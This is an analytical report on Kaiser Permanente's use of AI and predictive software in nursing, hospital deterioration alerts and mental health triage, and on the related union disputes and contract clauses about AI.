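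National Nurses United, the national union CNA is affiliated with, surveyed nurses in 2024. According to The Markup, half of the more than 2,000 nurses who responded said their employers used algorithms to analyze health records. Two-thirds said their own assessment had at some point differed from a computer's prediction, and six in ten did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when using AI.

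The results are weak evidence about Kaiser's call centers. The survey came from a union campaigning against hospital AI, and nurses who shared its concerns may have been more likely to respond. The disagreement figure also doesn't show whether the nurses or the system was right. Most nurses would probably disagree with even an excellent prediction system at some point.

### The protests and the 2026 contract talks

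Kaiser's nurses began protesting against AI well before the February 2026 dispute with therapists. 404 Media's *Nurses Protest 'Deeply Troubling' Use of AI in Hospitals* reports that hundreds gathered outside Kaiser in San Francisco in April 2024, the week the company was hosting a conference that would cover AI. CNA co-president Michelle Gutierrez Vo demanded that workers and unions have the power to decide "whether and how AI is deployed". Kaiser replied that "AI does not replace human assessment", and it gave the therapists almost the same answer nearly two years later. The tone-of-voice test began in the summer of 2024.

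On September 23, 2025, nurses picketed 22 Kaiser facilities over layoffs, alleged wage theft and untested technology, as announced in National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses across California to hold informational pickets protesting layoffs, wage theft*. AI was only one of several grievances. Gomez (2025) reports in *Kaiser Permanente nurses hit picket line to protest recent layoffs and AI* that dozens of nurses took part in Los Angeles early that morning. In March 2026, CNA members also held a one-day sympathy strike for the therapists.

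The nurses' own contract was then close to its August 31, 2026 expiration. Northern California members had ratified it in December 2022, according to National Nurses United's *21,000 Northern California Kaiser nurses ratify new four-year contract*, before Kaiser tested the tone tool or rolled out Abridge. Nurses at Kaiser's Los Angeles Medical Center have a separate CNA contract, which ran for another month.

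Kaiser and CNA met five times in July to negotiate the northern contract. Kaiser Permanente's *Negotiations underway on a new agreement* (2026) lists seven topics they had discussed, including staffing ratios and the use of travel nurses, but not AI. CNA had declined to tell The Markup what AI provisions it would seek.

Nurses picketed 22 sites again on September 1, the day after the northern contract was due to expire. These were informational pickets, not a strike. KALW's *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and AI* (2026) reported that the nurses' main demands were better staffing and a say in how Kaiser uses AI. Deb Capistrano, a San Francisco nurse, said in National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses to hold informational pickets at 22 California hospitals* that new technology "must be tested, regulated, and include us in the conversation".

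Amy Scott-Slovick, a nurse in Walnut Creek, told Local News Matters that Kaiser uses cameras in place of staff who would sit with patients who are confused or at risk of falling. When a patient tries to get up, she said, a remote monitor alerts the hospital, and a nurse may have to leave another patient to respond. CNA told The Markup that it had stopped a pilot program of this kind, but Scott-Slovick's account suggests that Kaiser still uses cameras this way in at least some places.

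Kaiser responded that its technology does not replace nurses or interfere with their clinical judgment, and that its contract with CNA already includes these principles. National Nurses United itself advertises contract language that prevents new technology from displacing nurses or their professional judgment.

The nurses therefore appear to have had something close to the promise the therapists want, but they still object to how Kaiser uses technology. Timing a call doesn't replace the nurse who answers it. Lowering a nurse's score for overriding software comes closer to interfering with clinical judgment, but the union would have to show that this happens and that the contract forbids it.

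CNA says its contract also requires Kaiser to give notice of new technology, but that notice doesn't always arrive, so it asks members to report new tools they encounter. According to UNAC/UHCP (2026), Kaiser has made a more specific promise to another group of its unions, to notify them of new AI that monitors productivity or performance.

CNA has won stronger terms elsewhere. In November 2025, about 25,000 CNA members at the University of California ratified a contract that the union says guarantees nurses a central role in selecting, designing and validating new technology, including AI. UCLA Faculty Association's *News of Ratification* (2025) reproduces the announcement. A similar clause at Kaiser could let nurses challenge a tone-rating tool before managers start using it.

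In October 2026, CNA announced that an arbitrator had ruled for the nurses in a long dispute over underpaid wages. KQED's *Kaiser Permanente to Pay Owed Wages to More Than 1,000 Nurses* (2026) reports that Kaiser must pay more than 1,000 nurses and that the union estimates the total at tens of millions of dollars. The dispute concerned a payroll error, not AI. As of early December, there were no reports of a contract settlement, a strike over the new contract or any agreed terms on AI.

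## The hospital system that predicts which patients will get worse

Kaiser runs the Advance Alert Monitor in its 21 Northern California hospitals. It estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours. Kaiser has published far stronger evidence for this program than for its telephone script or e-visit, and it suggests the program saves lives. The program is therefore a good test of the claim that Kaiser's AI harms patients.

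### From the medical record to the bedside

Patients who deteriorate on a ward often show signs 6 to 24 hours beforehand, according to *Development and validation of an electronic medical record-based alert score* (2016), by Kipnis, Turk and colleagues, who developed the program's formula. Staff can miss those signs. AHRQ, the federal agency for health care research, reports in *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) that only 3% to 4% of Kaiser's hospital admissions in the region led to a transfer to intensive care, but those patients accounted for up to a quarter of hospital deaths.

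According to Kaiser Permanente, the software reads almost 100 items in each patient's record every hour, including laboratory results, vital signs, neurological status, chronic illnesses and time spent in the hospital. It weights each item, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk that the patient will deteriorate. This method, logistic regression, is much simpler than the language model behind Abridge. Kaiser's researchers derived the weights from 649,418 hospital stays between 2010 and 2013, including 19,153 in which the patient deteriorated.

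When a patient's risk reaches 8%, the software alerts a specially trained registered nurse who works remotely. That nurse reads the chart and, if it supports the alert, contacts a rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital. The rapid response nurse must assess the patient and consult the doctor within three hours. The doctor can then change the treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange a palliative care consultation. Afterward, the remote nurse checks the chart to make sure the staff responded.

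In a pilot that began in 2013, clinicians at two hospitals saw the scores on their own screens, updated every six hours. When Kaiser expanded the program, it took the scores off those screens and added the remote nurses as intermediaries, as Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020) explain in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* This was meant to prevent alert fatigue, in which staff who get too many warnings stop paying attention to them.

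### The 2020 evaluation

Kaiser turned the program on at its other 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and January 2019, which gave its researchers a comparison group. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine, Escobar and colleagues (2020) calculated scores retrospectively for patients at every hospital. They then compared 15,487 stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold while the program was running with 28,462 in which a patient reached it before the hospital had started using the program.

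Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients in the program died, compared with 20.4% of the others. After adjusting for age, diagnosis, severity of illness and the general trend over time, the researchers estimated that the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%). The risk of admission to intensive care was 9% lower. They also checked whether the program harmed other patients by drawing attention away from them, and found no increase in deaths among those who never reached the threshold.

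Escobar and colleagues estimated that the program prevented 520 deaths per year. That figure makes sense only for a year in which all the hospitals were running the program, because most had not started it for most of the study. Applying their estimated difference of 3.8 percentage points to the 15,487 stays gives about 590 deaths avoided during the whole rollout.

The main weakness is that Kaiser did not assign patients to the program at random. The three hospitals with the most expected deaths and other outcomes started first, in random order. Geography and the availability of staff to set up the program determined the order of the other 16. Patients in the program were also treated later, on average, than those in the comparison group, so anything else that improved Kaiser's hospitals in those years could make the program look more effective. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment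 can fully replace randomization. Unadjusted death rates fell at all 19 hospitals after the program started, which is consistent with either a benefit from the program or a general improvement.

Escobar and colleagues couldn't find what had changed in bedside care. Patients in the two groups had similar treatments and vital-sign checks. The researchers acknowledged that a broader change in hospital culture might explain the results.

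The study also can't separate the effect of the software from that of the nurses. Kaiser dedicated the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses to each hospital, enough to keep one on duty around the clock. These nurses have no regular patients, and they also visit high-risk patients proactively. The study is good evidence for the program as a whole but much weaker evidence for the formula, because the nurses might have saved many of the same lives with a simpler score or none.

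### How many alerts are false alarms

The figures from Kipnis and colleagues make it possible to estimate the false alarms. At the 8% threshold, the program issues one new alert a day for every 35 patients, and it catches 49% of the patients who deteriorate. The average stay in their data lasted a little over three days. For every 1,000 hospital stays:

- The patients spend about 3,130 days in the hospital. One alert per 35 patient-days makes about 89 alerts.
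- About 29 patients deteriorate.
- The program catches about 14 of them and misses about 15.

That is about three alerts for every patient who deteriorates, or six for every one the program catches. If each of the 14 patients it catches sets off one alert, about five out of six alerts are false alarms.

Even the false alarms mostly involve very sick people. In the 2020 comparison group, where nobody acted on the scores, one in five patients who reached the threshold died within 30 days. The workload also seems manageable, at about 16,000 alerts a year across Kaiser's 21 hospitals, or roughly two a day at each. The pilot version did worse. It caught only about 25% of cases, and staff had to evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each true case, according to *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016).

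Simpler methods produce false alarms too. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can calculate by hand from vital signs, caught 40% of the deteriorating patients in Kaiser's data with the same number of alerts as Kaiser's formula. The formula would find two or three more patients per 1,000 stays. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) notes that NEWS2, the updated version used across England, also produces many false alarms.

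### Results from other hospitals

Early-warning systems haven't always helped. Escobar and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues in which alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths or admissions to intensive care. They also cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues that found no benefit from an automated version of NEWS, which frontline nurses largely ignored.

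The Epic Deterioration Index, which hundreds of hospitals get with their medical record software, did poorly when researchers outside the company tested it. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores using 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. The researchers estimated how often each score would rate a patient who was about to deteriorate as riskier than one who wasn't, so guessing would get 50%. The Epic index got 81%, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) got 83%, and eCART, a machine learning system, got 90%. At the high-risk setting, the Epic index gave a median warning of one hour, compared with eight for NEWS and 11 for eCART.

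Edelson and Churpek helped develop eCART, which competes with the Epic index, so they had an interest in the result. The Yale comparison did not include Kaiser's formula, but in 2016 Kaiser's researchers had found that it beat an earlier version of eCART. Tools seem to do well in comparisons run by their own developers. According to Edelson and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration considers AI early-warning scores medical devices but had cleared only two by October 2024, neither of them Epic's or Kaiser's.

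Hospitals have nevertheless reported good results with the Epic index. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared Stanford patients whose scores were just high enough to set off an alert with patients who fell just short, since the two groups should otherwise be very similar. Alerts reduced the share of patients who had a cardiac arrest, went to intensive care or needed a rapid response team by 10.4 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 20.1. The study found no significant effect on deaths.

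Gallo and colleagues listed Kaiser's evaluation among the studies vulnerable to bias. Their own method accounts better for general improvements over time, because patients on both sides of the threshold were in the hospital during the same period. But their analysis relied on only about 950 patients, too few to rule out a worthwhile reduction in deaths.

A much larger study of the Epic index, covering 23,132 patients at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey, appeared in July 2026. The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Rapid response teams saw high-risk patients in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%. As at Kaiser, other changes over the same period could have contributed to the fall in deaths.

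Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the study, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". If he is right, an index that predicts less well than NEWS could still help patients, because its alerts may bring a team to the bedside sooner. The researchers called for more work on which parts of the team's response save patients, as Perry (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*.

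Kaiser's formula has had one test far from its own hospitals. Bakkes, de Bie and colleagues (2024), in an abstract for the *43rd International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine*, applied it to 88,561 hospital stays in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands. It was more accurate than NEWS overall, but its alarms caught only 31.8% of adverse events. Retraining it on local patients raised that to 49.9%. Kaiser's own patients may also have changed, since Escobar and colleagues noted that its hospitals had become more selective about whom they admitted. The 49% figure comes from patients admitted between 2010 and 2013, so Kaiser should check it against recent patients.

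### Nurses' objections and the human check

The Markup's investigation mentions Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor but includes no complaint about it. Nurses object more generally that predictive tools contradict their own assessments and that managers may pressure them to comply, as in Kaiser's call centers. A 2026 California bill would protect staff who override software. Cathy Kennedy, president of the California Nurses Association, told The Markup that companies should establish that AI systems are effective and equitable before using them. The Advance Alert Monitor is fairly effective, but the main article on its 2020 evaluation doesn't break down the results by race.

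Kaiser usually replies that humans oversee its AI, and here the oversight is substantial. A registered nurse reads the chart, a second nurse assesses the patient and a doctor decides on treatment. Staff must look at the patient but are free to disagree with the software. A false alarm therefore takes some of their time, but is unlikely to lead to the wrong treatment unless they also misjudge the patient.

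Kaiser monitors whether rapid response nurses respond. They must document their assessment within three hours, and AHRQ reports that they have consistently followed the required process more than 90% of the time. Nurses who already object to having their calls timed may not welcome this deadline either, though it gets very sick patients more attention.

The remote nurses review only patients who set off an alert, so someone on the ward has to notice the half of deteriorating patients whom the software misses. *The fifth vital sign?*, a 2019 study, found that nurses' worry predicts deterioration within 24 hours, so a low score is a poor reason to dismiss a worried nurse. Dummett and colleagues wrote that their goal was "to replace medical intuition with analytic, evidence-based judgment". They meant that an alert should make a busy doctor stop and think, but nurses might understandably find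 that wording alarming. Kaiser kept all the usual ways of calling for help, whatever the patient's score.

Good results for this program don't show that Kaiser's other predictive tools are safe. The Markup reports that Kaiser uses an AI system called Preventus to determine when to discharge patients. An error by that system could send a patient home too early, with no nurse nearby to notice if they got worse.

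### Why mental health triage is different

The biggest difference is that a hospital patient whom the software misses still has a bed, a nurse and a doctor, because the Advance Alert Monitor adds a check to care that patients are already receiving. The mental health tools help decide what care people get, so a depressed member whose condition the e-visit underestimates may get a self-care app, and a suicidal caller who gives a clerk the wrong answer may wait ten business days.

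The hospital software also uses better information. It reads new measurements every hour, including blood test results, which don't depend on what a patient chooses to report. The e-visit relies on a questionnaire that the patient answers once and in which they can play down hopelessness.

Staffing also differs, because Kaiser assigned nurses to respond to the hospital alerts but took licensed clinicians off the first mental health call. A closer equivalent in mental health would keep clinicians on that call and use the questionnaire to pick out patients who need to be seen sooner. Kaiser could introduce this one clinic at a time, as it did in its hospitals, and compare how patients fared before and after each clinic started.

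## Whether AI has cost Kaiser workers their jobs

There is no public evidence that Kaiser has laid off a therapist because of AI, but it has moved work from some of its triage clinicians to clerks and the e-visit. Both sides' claims about whether technology has "replaced" therapists can therefore be true, depending on what they mean by the word. Besides laying workers off, an employer can move them to other duties, leave their posts empty when they go, or give their work to cheaper staff or an outside company. The notices that Kaiser files with the state show only layoffs.

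### Layoffs

LayoffTracker's *Kaiser Foundation Hospitals layoffs in 2025*, which compiles official notices, lists 539 workers as laid off, all in California. That is about 0.3% of Kaiser's employees in the state.

Most of the reported job cuts were in offices. Kaiser planned to cut 64 jobs by late April 2025, mainly in business functions and IT, after 52 in January, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser to cut 64 jobs in California*. The largest round, of 216 workers, came that fall. Most of those jobs were in IT and food services, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser to lay off 216 workers in California*. Some of the planned cuts were in patient care. KQED reported that Kaiser planned to lay off dozens of outpatient nurses in San Rafael.

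Kaiser explained the fall layoffs by saying it had to put "our people and resources where they are needed most". That explanation neither mentions AI nor rules it out. AI can do some of the work of IT and office staff, so it may have contributed to those cuts. It seems less likely to have led to the food service layoffs.

In September 2026 Kaiser gave notice of another 147 layoffs in California, effective November 20. Kaiser said all of them were in business and administrative roles, according to KOGO News' *Kaiser Cuts Hit San Diego* (2026). San Diego County lost 72 jobs and Alameda County, which includes Kaiser's Oakland headquarters, lost 34. Other large companies, including Workday and Chevron, were cutting office jobs in the same area, according to Lyman's *Tri-Valley employers implement mass layoffs* (2026).

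Kaiser Permanente told its Northern California therapists in March 2026 that it had never had a "reduction in force" of mental health clinicians in the region. *Kaiser mental health strike to start at 6am Wednesday March 18* (2026), the strike announcement from the therapists' union, NUHW, does not identify any therapist whom Kaiser had laid off. In it, the union objects to Kaiser seeking, in the new contract, the power to lay off therapists.

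### Headcounts and unfilled posts

Kaiser Permanente's *Fast facts* lists employee counts that include nurses, clerical staff and other caregivers but not doctors. The table compares the counts for September 30, 2024 and September 30, 2026.

| | September 2024 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Kaiser | 223,883 | 225,461 | +0.7% |
| Northern California | 92,253 | 90,732 | −1.6% |
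| Southern California | 88,677 | 93,010 | +4.9% |

Northern California lost about 1,500 employees while its membership grew from 4.6 million to 4.7 million. Layoffs explain only part of the drop. Even if all 539 workers in the 2025 notices had been in the north, the region would still have lost nearly 1,000 others. WARN Firehose's *Kaiser Permanente Layoffs & WARN Notices*, another compilation, listed no notices for 2026 before the September filing. Kaiser probably didn't replace everyone who quit or retired, though transfers between regions or a change in how it counts employees could also explain some of the drop.

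These totals can't show whether AI was responsible. Southern California, where clerks have used scoring software in mental health triage since 2019, added more than 4,000 employees. The northern therapists also make up less than 3% of their region's workforce, so even a large change in their numbers would be hard to see in the total.

### The Walnut Creek triage team

The clearest case of lost posts is at Kaiser's medical center in Walnut Creek. Triage clinician Harimandir Khalsa was on a team of nine when she joined the psychiatry department there. Just over three years later, in August 2026, she told Romeo that only three were left. She had given NPR the figures that spring, so most or all of the reduction had happened by then.

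The timing fits the union's account. Khalsa must have started around the middle of 2023, a few months before clerks took over the phone line in January 2024. Triage was also a job in its own right. According to NUHW (2025), Kaiser had hired licensed therapists specifically for triage in many parts of Northern California and given them the title "Triage Clinician".

But all the published figures come from Khalsa. She is well placed to know how many colleagues she has, but Kaiser has not publicly confirmed her numbers. There are also no comparable figures for other clinics, so the team may have shrunk more or less than most.

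It's also unclear where the other six went. If Kaiser has never had a reduction in force, as it says, it didn't lay them off. They may have moved to other duties, as Marcucci-Morris did, or quit or retired. Some may still do triage at the regional center that takes emergency calls from the clerks. Walnut Creek was one of the sites of the fall 2025 layoffs, according to the Los Angeles Daily News' *KP laying off 216 workers, deepening tensions amid nurses' labor talks* (2025), but those layoffs mainly affected IT and food service workers.

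### Where the triage work went

Khalsa told NPR that telephone service representatives now do the jobs her team used to do. KQED's *Northern California Kaiser therapists hold 1-day strike over AI patient care concerns* attributes the change to both telephone operators and online questionnaires that "use AI", though Kaiser denies that the e-visit uses AI in clinical decisions. Nobody has published the share of patients who come in by phone or by questionnaire, so it isn't possible to tell how many of the six posts were replaced by telephone staff and how many by software.

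A rough calculation suggests that clerks with a short script could account for most of the change without any help from software. Khalsa takes almost two dozen triage calls a day. If each of her six former colleagues took 22, that would be 132 calls a day. Licensed clinicians used to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each call, so 132 calls would have taken them 22 to 33 hours. Clerks spending three minutes on each would need less than seven hours. In practice Kaiser would need more than one clerk, since calls don't come in at even intervals, but it would still need far fewer hours of work, from people it pays less.

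Some of the work has gone to patients. Marcucci-Morris told Romeo that primary care doctors used to refer people directly to mental health care, and someone would then contact the patient to schedule an appointment. Now patients may have to use an app, deal with call center staff or call a number they are given. In her view, this makes patients "their own care coordinators".

Outside companies probably had little to do with the cuts to the triage team, because they mostly treat patients whom a clerk or the e-visit has already sent to them. They could affect Kaiser's therapists more, since those therapists may never see the patients sent to Two Chairs or Meru Health. But if Kaiser's therapists are fully booked, outside referrals add care without taking work from them. To tell which is happening, one would need to know how many patients Kaiser sends out and whether its own clinicians had room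 for them.

### Reassigned clinicians and misdirected patients

Marcucci-Morris did triage at Kaiser's telepsychiatry intake hub from 2019 until Kaiser reassigned her in May 2025. She attributes the move to Kaiser's overhaul of triage. She still works at Kaiser as a therapist, but she has lost the work she specialized in. A reassigned clinician may also be easier to lay off later if many others can do the new job.

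Marcucci-Morris and Khalsa told Romeo that they now spend more time on "service recovery", or repairing the trust of patients whose care has fallen short of their expectations. "More often than not, I'm de-escalating an upset patient," Marcucci-Morris said. People complain to Khalsa of being "sent all over the place".

This reduces the savings from the new system. If a clerk saves a clinician ten minutes but sends the patient to the wrong place, a clinician may later spend longer calming the patient and starting again. Kaiser would save clinicians' time overall only if such cases were uncommon enough. The clinicians who remain are also likely to find a day of calls from angry patients more tiring than a day of ordinary triage. Both accounts come from union members during a contract dispute, and neither clinician gave figures for the time they spent on such calls before 2024.

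### Kaiser's hiring

Kaiser spokesperson Kathleen Chambers told Romeo that the company's technology is "designed to support — not replace — clinical judgment". Kaiser's strongest evidence is its hiring. It says it increased the number of licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25% in five years and doubled its mental health workforce in ten. Over 400 trainees a year enroll in its mental health training programs. One of these, the Mental Health Scholars Academy, had 244 graduates as of 2025, according to Kaiser Permanente's *People and purpose*.

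Kaiser would have little reason to train so many therapists if it expected to need far fewer soon. The figures are good evidence that it is not already replacing therapists on a large scale.

Kaiser's growth figures are less useful for judging what happened to triage. If Kaiser's count is close to the 2,400 workers in NUHW's northern unit, growth of 25% means about 480 more clinicians than five years ago. Losing six triage posts in Walnut Creek, and similar numbers at several other clinics, would barely affect that total. The five-year period also began well before the January 2024 change, so most of the increase may have come before it. Yearly figures that separated triage from treatment would show whether Kaiser kept hiring afterward.

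Growth in staff also has to be compared with growth in demand. Kaiser says mental health visits doubled over six years. The staffing and visit figures may not cover the same regions, but if they are roughly comparable, visits grew much faster than the number of clinicians. Kaiser could employ more therapists than ever and still rely more on clerks, software and outside companies.

### What AI has replaced elsewhere

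Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said in March 2026 that she had not yet seen AI replace any jobs in mental health care. She said this was partly because no AI product could replace psychotherapy by a human (Chatterjee, *A strike by therapists spotlights a growing concern*).

Wright's view deserves some weight because she follows the whole field and was not a party to the dispute, although it was an observation and not a survey result. It is also compatible with what Khalsa describes, since clerks reading from a script can take over a triage clinician's job without AI replacing anyone. Wright's explanation applies much better to therapy than to triage, where a system has to ask questions and choose an appointment but doesn't have to treat the patient.

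John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told NPR that he wasn't seeing much clinical use of AI. He said the tools were not well tested and could be very expensive to run because they need a large IT team. Cost may protect jobs in small practices for a while, but it is less of an obstacle for Kaiser, which already has IT staff and can spread the cost across millions of members.

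Clerks may be the workers most at risk. In January 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a study of which workers AI threatens most, based on how exposed an occupation is to AI and how easily its workers could move to other jobs. According to GovTech, medical administrative assistants were vulnerable on both measures, because AI is getting better at the kind of work they do and they are less likely to have the skills or support they would need to change jobs. Office clerks were also among the most vulnerable.

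Kaiser's telephone service representatives do similar work. An intake chatbot like Limbic's could ask their scripted questions and book the appointments. If Kaiser adopted one, it might need fewer representatives before it needed fewer therapists. But a job exposed to AI isn't necessarily lost, since an employer could use the software to answer calls faster and keep the same staff. The study also was not about Kaiser.

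### Which fears are forecasts

Evidence supports the fear that Kaiser would take work away from licensed clinicians. Kaiser confirms that clerks now ask callers the screening questions, and two clinicians have described what happened to their jobs. The evidence that AI caused this is much weaker, because the clerks in Northern California follow a script and the e-visit may be a fixed scoring procedure rather than AI.

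Therapists fear losing their jobs to AI, but this is still a forecast, and the union often describes it as one. In its strike announcement, NUHW says Kaiser is already using AI to replace therapists' work but is only "setting the stage" to replace the therapists themselves. KQED's *Kaiser therapists take key step toward 1-day strike* describes the threat of layoffs in much the same way.

The forecast has some basis. Kaiser has already moved clinical work to cheaper staff when it thought it could, and its record of never laying off these clinicians comes from years when no software could plausibly do their jobs. That record may be a poor guide if AI becomes good enough to provide therapy, so the therapists have reason to want a promise before then.

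## The Northern California therapists' contract fight

Kaiser's Northern California therapists began bargaining on a new contract in July 2025. Seventeen months later, they had neither a contract nor the promise about AI. They were also trying to keep protections they had won in a 2022 strike.

### From the 2022 strike to an expired contract

That strike began on August 15, 2022 and lasted ten weeks. State investigators found that Kaiser cancelled 11,803 therapy appointments in that time, according to the National Union of Healthcare Workers. People's World's *Kaiser Permanente mental health clinicians ratify contract, ending 10-week strike* reports that members approved the resulting contract by 1,561 votes to 36. The contract gave therapists more time to answer patients' messages and prepare for sessions, and it set scheduling rules to shorten the wait for return appointments. Kaiser Permanente's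 *KP and NUHW reach tentative agreement* (2022), a joint statement with the union, promised "collaborative efforts" to improve access to care.

The contract expired on September 30, 2025. That summer, Kaiser had made the demands that the union calls the "Terrible Three", which NUHW's *San Francisco Supervisors to Hold Special Hearing on Kaiser Contract Demands* (2026) blames for the deadlock that followed. Kaiser wanted to be able to lay off therapists if it sent more patients to outside providers, and it wanted sole control over how it organizes mental health care. On AI, the union mainly objected that Kaiser would not promise to use the technology only to assist therapists.

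The two sides made little progress over the winter. On January 29 they agreed on a safety article, under which Kaiser would give clinicians its policies on workplace violence and patients who make threats. On February 27 Kaiser raised its wage offer from 17% to 17.5% over four years, according to Kaiser Permanente (2026). By then the therapists had voted to strike.

### The strike of March 18

The union called this an unfair labor practice strike, based on a charge that Kaiser had overhauled triage without bargaining. Under a rule that goes back to the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*, an employer may permanently replace workers who strike over pay, but not those who strike over an unfair labor practice. That protection depends on the charge being sound, and filing one only starts an investigation by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that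 enforces labor law at private companies.

About 2,400 therapists struck for a day, along with some 23,000 nurses and a group of stationary engineers, who run building equipment such as boilers. They picketed in Oakland, Sacramento, Santa Clara, Santa Rosa and Fresno, according to People's World's *Kaiser mental health therapists strike to uphold patient care* (2026). The 2,400 figure is the size of the whole bargaining unit, so it probably includes any therapists who worked that day.

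The nurses' support made the strike about ten times as large, but Kaiser said it would not bring a deal any closer. The day before the strike, Kaiser representative Jordan Scott told The Business Journal (2026) that it "shouldn't impact service delivery".

The dispute was about more than AI. Emma Olsen, a clinical psychologist at Kaiser in Vallejo, told People's World that Kaiser's proposals would make it much harder to return patients' calls, keep proper records and coordinate care with other providers. Olsen wanted Kaiser to hire more therapists, and said there was no evidence yet that AI treatments worked.

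### Kaiser's AI committee and the move to mediation

Within two weeks of the strike, the union presented new counterproposals on technology and wages. Kaiser Permanente replied in *Bargaining continues with key proposals on the table* (2026) that it was considering them, but that it would not be "prudent or productive" to accept contract language that limited its ability to adapt.

Kaiser then offered a committee of managers, clinicians and union representatives. Kaiser Permanente (2026) says the committee would give "input and recommendations" on how Kaiser introduces and uses AI in mental health care, and that the union rejected the idea without discussing its substance. NUHW (2026) calls the committee "powerless" because Kaiser could veto the union's appointments and ignore the recommendations.

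If the union's description is right, the committee couldn't stop Kaiser from using a tool, but it could tell clinicians about new tools before they arrived. Kaiser's nurses say this doesn't always happen now. Advance notice would be a useful addition to a promise about jobs, but a poor substitute for one.

After 34 bargaining sessions, the two sides agreed in June to bring in a mediator, who can suggest terms but not impose them. In *An update on contract negotiations* (2026), Kaiser accused the union's leaders of stalling because they weren't available until August. Four days of mediation, from August 11 to 14, produced no progress, according to NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026). The therapists authorized a three-day strike but did not set a date. As of early December, there were no reports of a deal, a second strike or new mediation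 dates.

The therapists lose money the longer they go without a contract, because the raises Kaiser is offering aren't backdated to when the old one expired. The offer includes raises of 5% on ratification, 4.5% in October 2026 and 4% in each of the next two Octobers. Kaiser told the therapists in *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) that a full-time therapist with a master's degree and seven years' experience could already have earned up to $5,900 more by accepting its earlier proposals. The October 2026 raise also depended on a ratified contract, so they may have lost that too.

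Kaiser has said the talks are at a "standstill". A legal "impasse" would have greater consequences, because an employer that has bargained in good faith to a genuine impasse can generally put its final offer into effect without the union's consent.

### The San Francisco hearing

On July 21, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors held a hearing on Kaiser's proposals. The board had asked the chief executives of Kaiser's health plan and its Northern California medical group to report in person (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2026). Kaiser declined, but it had sent the board a letter on July 16, according to *San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

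San Francisco has a stake in the dispute as a customer. The city, its school district and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums in 2025 to cover more than 39,000 employees and retirees, KQED reported. The union says Kaiser insures 28% of the city's residents.

Molly Parsons, a union member, told the supervisors that Kaiser's integrated system was "an excellent model" and asked why Kaiser wanted to separate mental health care from it. Her objection to outsourcing is reasonable, since an outside therapist can't easily talk to the patient's Kaiser doctor. Kaiser did not attend the hearing. Board president Rafael Mandelman said its absence suggested that the workers' picture of the company was "pretty accurate", according to NUHW's *San Francisco supervisors show support for Kaiser therapists at special hearing* (2026). But a company in the middle of bargaining has other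 reasons to avoid a public hearing, especially one about the harm its proposals might do.

The supervisors voted unanimously on September 1 to urge Kaiser to withdraw the three demands. KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health* (2026) reported that one of them would let Kaiser refer more patients to AI-based therapy platforms. Kaiser repeated to the station that it does not use AI to replace clinicians.

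The resolution doesn't bind Kaiser, and a city has limited power to go further. In *Golden State Transit v. Los Angeles* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles could not make a taxi company settle a strike as a condition of renewing its franchise.

### The clause Kaiser signed in Southern California

The union's best argument at the hearing was that Kaiser had already accepted the promise elsewhere. Its Southern California therapists began a 196-day strike in October 2024. NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract* lists three core issues: wages, pensions and time for work outside appointments. After eight workers held a five-day hunger strike, talks picked up with help from two mediators, former state health secretary Mark Ghaly and former Sacramento mayor Darrell Steinberg.

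The contract brought raises of 20% over four years, a $2,500 bonus, a new pension plan and five protected hours a week for paperwork and patients' messages. The vote stood at 1,799 to 24 a day before it closed. The union did not mention AI in its announcement, so it apparently did not consider the clause at the center of the northern dispute a major gain at the time.

The clause is in Article 29 of NUHW's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026), which runs to September 30, 2028. In it, Kaiser and the union agree that new technology, which the article defines to include AI, "is not intended to replace, but to assist" the employees the union represents.

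In its fact sheet for the San Francisco hearing, NUHW quotes this as "is not to replace but to assist", leaving out the word "intended". The actual clause is a little weaker, since Kaiser could introduce a tool with good intentions and still end up needing fewer therapists. Both versions describe a purpose, and neither prohibits layoffs.

Other parts of Article 29 are firmer. Kaiser must notify the union before it introduces or modifies technology that materially affects working conditions. If the union asks, Kaiser must involve a regional committee to ensure that the introduction follows the article. Kaiser also promises that new technology won't jeopardize any employee's license, which could matter to a therapist whose name is on a note that software wrote.

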